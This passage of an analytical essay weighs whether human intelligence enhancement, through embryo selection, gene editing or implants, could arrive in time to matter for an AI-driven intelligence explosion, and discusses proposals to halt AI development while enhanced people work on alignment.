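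### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at programming and then takes over more and more of AI research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 mentioned technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit and five named data.

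Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, since AI can produce any number of them but most are mediocre. One PhD student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise an important idea in advance.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers attributed this difference to having seen first-hand how quickly past objections proved wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have investors to impress. Some academics, meanwhile, said that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage a career. It is hard to tell which group's views these incentives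 distort more.

The interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers accept them, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the growth in Anthropic's index. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves, which would make it even harder for outsiders to measure what AI contributes.

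### What AI research can tell us about enhanced people

If AI research starts to accelerate by itself, that will be strong evidence for the progress premise, because it will show that in at least one field more research capacity can outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It will be weaker evidence that greater intelligence was the cause. Better AI software usually gives a company both better automated researchers and more of them, and the returns to software research combine the two effects. Tadepalli wanted to distinguish quality from quantity, but within a single task he also treats an AI that does outstanding work as equivalent to a cheaper one that does adequate work.

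It also wouldn't show that enhanced people could do the same. With returns of 1.07, θ has to exceed about 0.93 in software. AI exceeds that threshold only because copying gives it a θ of 1. Enhanced people can't copy themselves, and their threshold is about 3.1.

We could learn more from a failure, depending on its cause. If AI research stalls because companies run out of computing power for experiments, enhanced biologists would probably face a worse bottleneck, since their experiments take months or years and AI experiments often take hours or days. If it stalls because programmers have found most of the ways to make software efficient, that wouldn't be evidence about how much brains can be improved.

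AI could also provide evidence about intelligence beyond the human range, where there are almost no people to study. A company could run a new model with the same number of copies, the same speed and the same chips for experiments as the previous model, and compare what the two discover. If the new model chose experiments better than any person could and made more discoveries as a result, higher intelligence would still be leading to more discoveries above the human level. That would support the ideas premise for people with an IQ far above 160, at least if enhanced people were better at the same things as the AI.

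## Whether enhanced people would arrive in time to matter

A couple who choose among their embryos in 2027 can expect a baby in 2028. If the child starts a doctorate at 22, she will begin research in 2050. A prodigy might start sooner, as John von Neumann did, publishing serious mathematics at about 20. But most people take longer, and the inventors in Benjamin Jones's American data got their first patent at about 29, which for this child would be 2057.

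Whether enhanced people could play any part in an intelligence explosion depends mainly on how soon AI can do research without human help, and forecasts of that differ by decades.

### The dates

OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, around the time the baby is born. Companies tend to set ambitious targets, but some outside forecasts are not much later. In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, when the child would be four. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in *The Problem* that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still twenty years away.

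The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in the spring of 2026 expected a much longer wait for artificial general intelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their median date as 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the survey's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could take over AI research well before that.

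The child would be about twenty years too late under the fast forecasts and roughly on time under the slow one. More powerful genetic methods would come later. One gene-editing entrepreneur guessed in 2025 that embryos edited for exceptional intelligence were five to eight years away, and those children would then have to grow up.

| Method | When its supporters expect it | When it could first affect research |
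|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos | Already on sale | About 2050 |
| Heavily edited embryos (the entrepreneur's guess) | Early 2030s | Mid-2050s |
| Heavily edited embryos (Visscher and colleagues) | By about 2055 | By the late 2070s |
| Implants that send information faster than speech (Musk) | Around 2030 | Around 2030, if faster output helps research |
| Microscopic robots in the brain (Kurzweil) | 2030s | 2030s |
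| Editing genes in adult brains | No agreed date | Unknown |

The law affects the second and third rows most. Since 2015, Congress has barred American regulators from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Every further year of the ban could delay the first American researchers of this kind by a year. Embryo scoring is legal in the United States, so the date of 2050 doesn't depend on a change in the law.

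Only methods that work on adults could arrive early enough to matter under the fast forecasts, and even people who badly want enhancement to succeed doubt those methods. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen turned to enhancement after about a decade of work on AI safety, much of it at MIRI. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he notes that present electrodes kill more neurons than they record. He thinks an implant would probably need more than a million connections to help much with problem-solving, far more than any has now. His optimistic ceiling for gene editing in adults is a gain of two or three standard deviations.

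In 2026 he became an adviser on a $2 million to $4 million grant round for human enhancement. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), he asks to hear from anyone who has a good way to get gene editors into the brain. He would like a method faster than genetics but doesn't see one that seems likely to work.

### If AI comes first

Suppose AI can do all of AI research by 2035, when an enhanced child born in 2028 would be seven. By the time she starts her doctorate, machines might be doing 99 percent of the world's research. If human and machine output simply add up, a treatment that made every human scientist 30 percent more productive would raise the total by 0.3 percent. People could matter more if they still did something the machines could not, but this becomes less likely the longer the machines have been improving.

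In that future, enhancement is a result of the intelligence explosion. AI might find better ways to get gene-editing tools into neurons or design electrodes that don't destroy tissue. Patients would still need time to recover, and children would still need time to grow up, so enhanced people might appear long after the fastest progress had ended. People might still want the treatment to understand a world run largely by machines, or to enjoy being cleverer.

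The number of enhanced children would also be tiny at first. If 10,000 were born in 2028, each with an IQ five points higher than it would otherwise have been, about a hundred might become researchers. By the rough conversion from Olympiad scores, each of those researchers would produce about 9 percent more research. Together they would add the equivalent of nine researchers to the almost nine million the world already had in 2018.

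A reader raised the timing objection in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), and Benson-Tilsen replied that there is a "quite substantial chance" of having enough time. He also argues that speeding up enhancement helps even if it will probably arrive too late. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI arrives between 2050 and 2060. Moving the first enhanced researchers from 2060 to 2050 makes a difference only in that case. If they then cut the risk of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, the overall risk falls by one percentage point. The reasoning is sound, but a philanthropist would have to compare that reduction with what the same money could do for AI safety now.

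### If AI stalls

AI progress might stall for lack of money, electricity or good ideas, and then human ability would matter for much longer. But the stall would have to last long enough for enhanced children to grow up and become researchers. Neither of the field's two famous slumps, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, lasted that long.

Even if AI progress stalled for 25 years, researchers would still use existing AI tools, so enhanced people would join a research system better equipped than today's. They would also be useful because countries could not keep enlarging their research workforces indefinitely.

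Benson-Tilsen estimates that embryo methods still under development could add more than 50 IQ points using existing polygenic scores. That gain would multiply a researcher's output by about 2.4, according to the Olympiad conversion. If every researcher in the world gained that much, technology would end up about a third more advanced than otherwise, a lead of about fourteen years at 2 percent growth. The estimates of the technological gain and the lead use the β of 3.1 from American productivity data.

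If each generation then gained another 50 points, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at about 1.1 percent a year. That would be valuable if growth were otherwise fading, and enhancement might well be the main cause of progress. Growth would still be slower than in the twentieth century, and the useful common variants would probably run out after a generation or two.

### If enhanced people build the AI

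Enhanced people could also set off an intelligence explosion by building advanced AI. Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that smarter people would do better computer science and might manage to build advanced AI even if it were too difficult for people today. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* summarises his view that biological enhancement may produce a weak form of superintelligence by itself and could also speed up work on AI. The reading-group notes in *SRG 4* add that most of the paths he describes probably end in machine superintelligence.

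The argument that enhancement would cause an explosion is easiest to defend if machines take over the process after one round of enhancement. A purely biological cycle has to clear a high threshold in every round, but the threshold is much lower for software that can copy itself.

But enhancement might only bring an intelligence explosion forward. Suppose ordinary researchers would need another 20 years to build an AI that can carry on the research by itself. If enhanced people filled a fifth of the research jobs and each produced twice as much as an ordinary researcher, total output would rise by 20 percent and the AI would arrive after about 17 years. Enhancement would be the decisive cause only if ordinary people could never have built the AI.

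Bostrom doesn't think enhancement would let people keep up with machines, since a computer can ultimately process far more information than any brain. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he writes that enhancement "would hasten the day when machines overtake us". He still considers it beneficial on balance, because more competent people would be in charge of the transition.

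If enhancement doubled the speed of work on both AI and AI safety, AI would arrive in half the time, with the same amount of safety work done as before. Enhancement would therefore have to speed up safety work more than AI development to improve safety. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a reason to expect this, which is that greater intelligence should improve foresight more than it improves trial and error. Engineers can build more capable AI largely by trial and error, but a safety method for superhuman AI may have to work the first time, which takes foresight. However, enhanced graduates would go where the jobs were, and AI companies might hire most of them to make AI more capable.

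Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives several answers to the worry that enhancement would produce more people who build dangerous AI. One is a version of the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord proposed in 2006. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making them more intelligent probably would reduce it. But anyone who thinks AI is the main danger can reject the first premise, because a less intelligent humanity might never build superhuman AI.

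He also hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger more clearly and stop, but the record so far is discouraging. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and they kept building AI. They may each believe that somebody worse would build it if they stopped, and a higher IQ wouldn't remove that problem.

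Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that enhancement would weaken the motive for building AI. People want AI largely because they hope it will cure diseases and make them richer. If millions of exceptionally able people were already doing this, there would be less reason to risk building a dangerous machine. But those people wouldn't be at work before the 2050s, which is too late for someone who has cancer in 2030.

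### Halting AI and enhancing people first

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, therefore propose shutting down frontier AI development first. Scientists would then raise some people's intelligence a step or two beyond Einstein's, and these people would have years or decades to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give a superhuman AI goals that are safe for humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan can't run alongside an AI race.

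They think alignment is solvable but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were often sure they were about to make gold. A sufficiently able person might notice her own rationalisations and expect success only when she was going to succeed. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that unenhanced researchers with a hundred years to work would settle on a "plausible-sounding non-solution" that killed everyone.

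It is too early to conclude that ordinary people can't make AI safe, because AI safety is a young field that has had far less money than AI development. A halt to AI development would give ordinary people decades to work on the problem too. It also isn't clear that greater intelligence would make people less overconfident, since brilliant scientists have defended bad theories all their lives, and Einstein resisted standard quantum mechanics until he died.

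The plan also needs enhanced people to be trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so others could judge their characters in the usual way. They accept that such a group might try to seize power, and recommend choosing visibly kind people, raising their intelligence slowly and putting them in well-designed institutions. Most of this advice suits adults but not embryos, because nobody knows which embryos will turn out to be kind, and the increase in their intelligence comes all at once.

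Benson-Tilsen aims for people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he estimates one person in a trillion reaches. His 50 points are only 3.3 standard deviations, so parents of average ability would need a far better polygenic score to have such a child. He doesn't want to go beyond seven, because larger changes bring larger risks.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the book's supplement, suggests that even if enhanced people couldn't solve alignment, they might still be better at designing treaties and institutions that keep dangerous AI from being built.

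### The power to do harm

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned early against enhancing intelligence alone in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008). They argued that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that science keeps making great harm easier. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and help more people use it, including the few who want to kill on a large scale. They concluded that research into cognitive enhancement must go together with research into moral enhancement, which would make people more altruistic or just. They thought moral enhancement was possible in principle but probably far off.

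Suppose 10,000 people could make a deadly virus by themselves, and one person in 100,000 would want to. The expected number of attackers is 0.1. If enhancement gave a million people the ability, the expected number would be ten. More people would also be working on vaccines, but the defenders would have to succeed every time.

Benson-Tilsen draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones do, so a greater supply of ideas should help good projects most. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only someone with a great deal of knowledge can heal the patient by doing so.

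His argument works for harms that anyone can already do, because extra intelligence adds little to them. It works less well for harms that are still too difficult for nearly everyone, such as engineering a pandemic or building superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen's answer is to make enhancement widely available, so that the law-abiding majority gets better at restraining everyone else. That would prevent a small enhanced elite from taking over, but it would also give the largest number of people the ability to cause these harms. The carefully chosen team that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would limit that ability to a few people, but those few could become the elite that takes over.

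### How long a halt would have to last

If heavily edited embryos became possible in 2032, the children would start research in the mid-2050s. If they then took ten years to solve alignment, a halt that began in 2027 would have to last nearly forty years. Methods for enhancing adults could shorten this a lot if any of them worked.

Such a halt would get harder to enforce every year. According to Tadepalli's figures, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Even if a ban slowed research so much that one year's gains took ten, the same AI capability would need about a tenth of the computing power after 25 years. If the price of computing also halved every two and a half years, the cost would fall by another factor of a thousand. Inspectors who began by watching the largest data centres would then have to watch ones ten thousand times cheaper, unless the halt also covered chipmaking.

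The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for almost two decades. Bans on human cloning have held up better, although there is very little profit to be made from cloning babies. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born.
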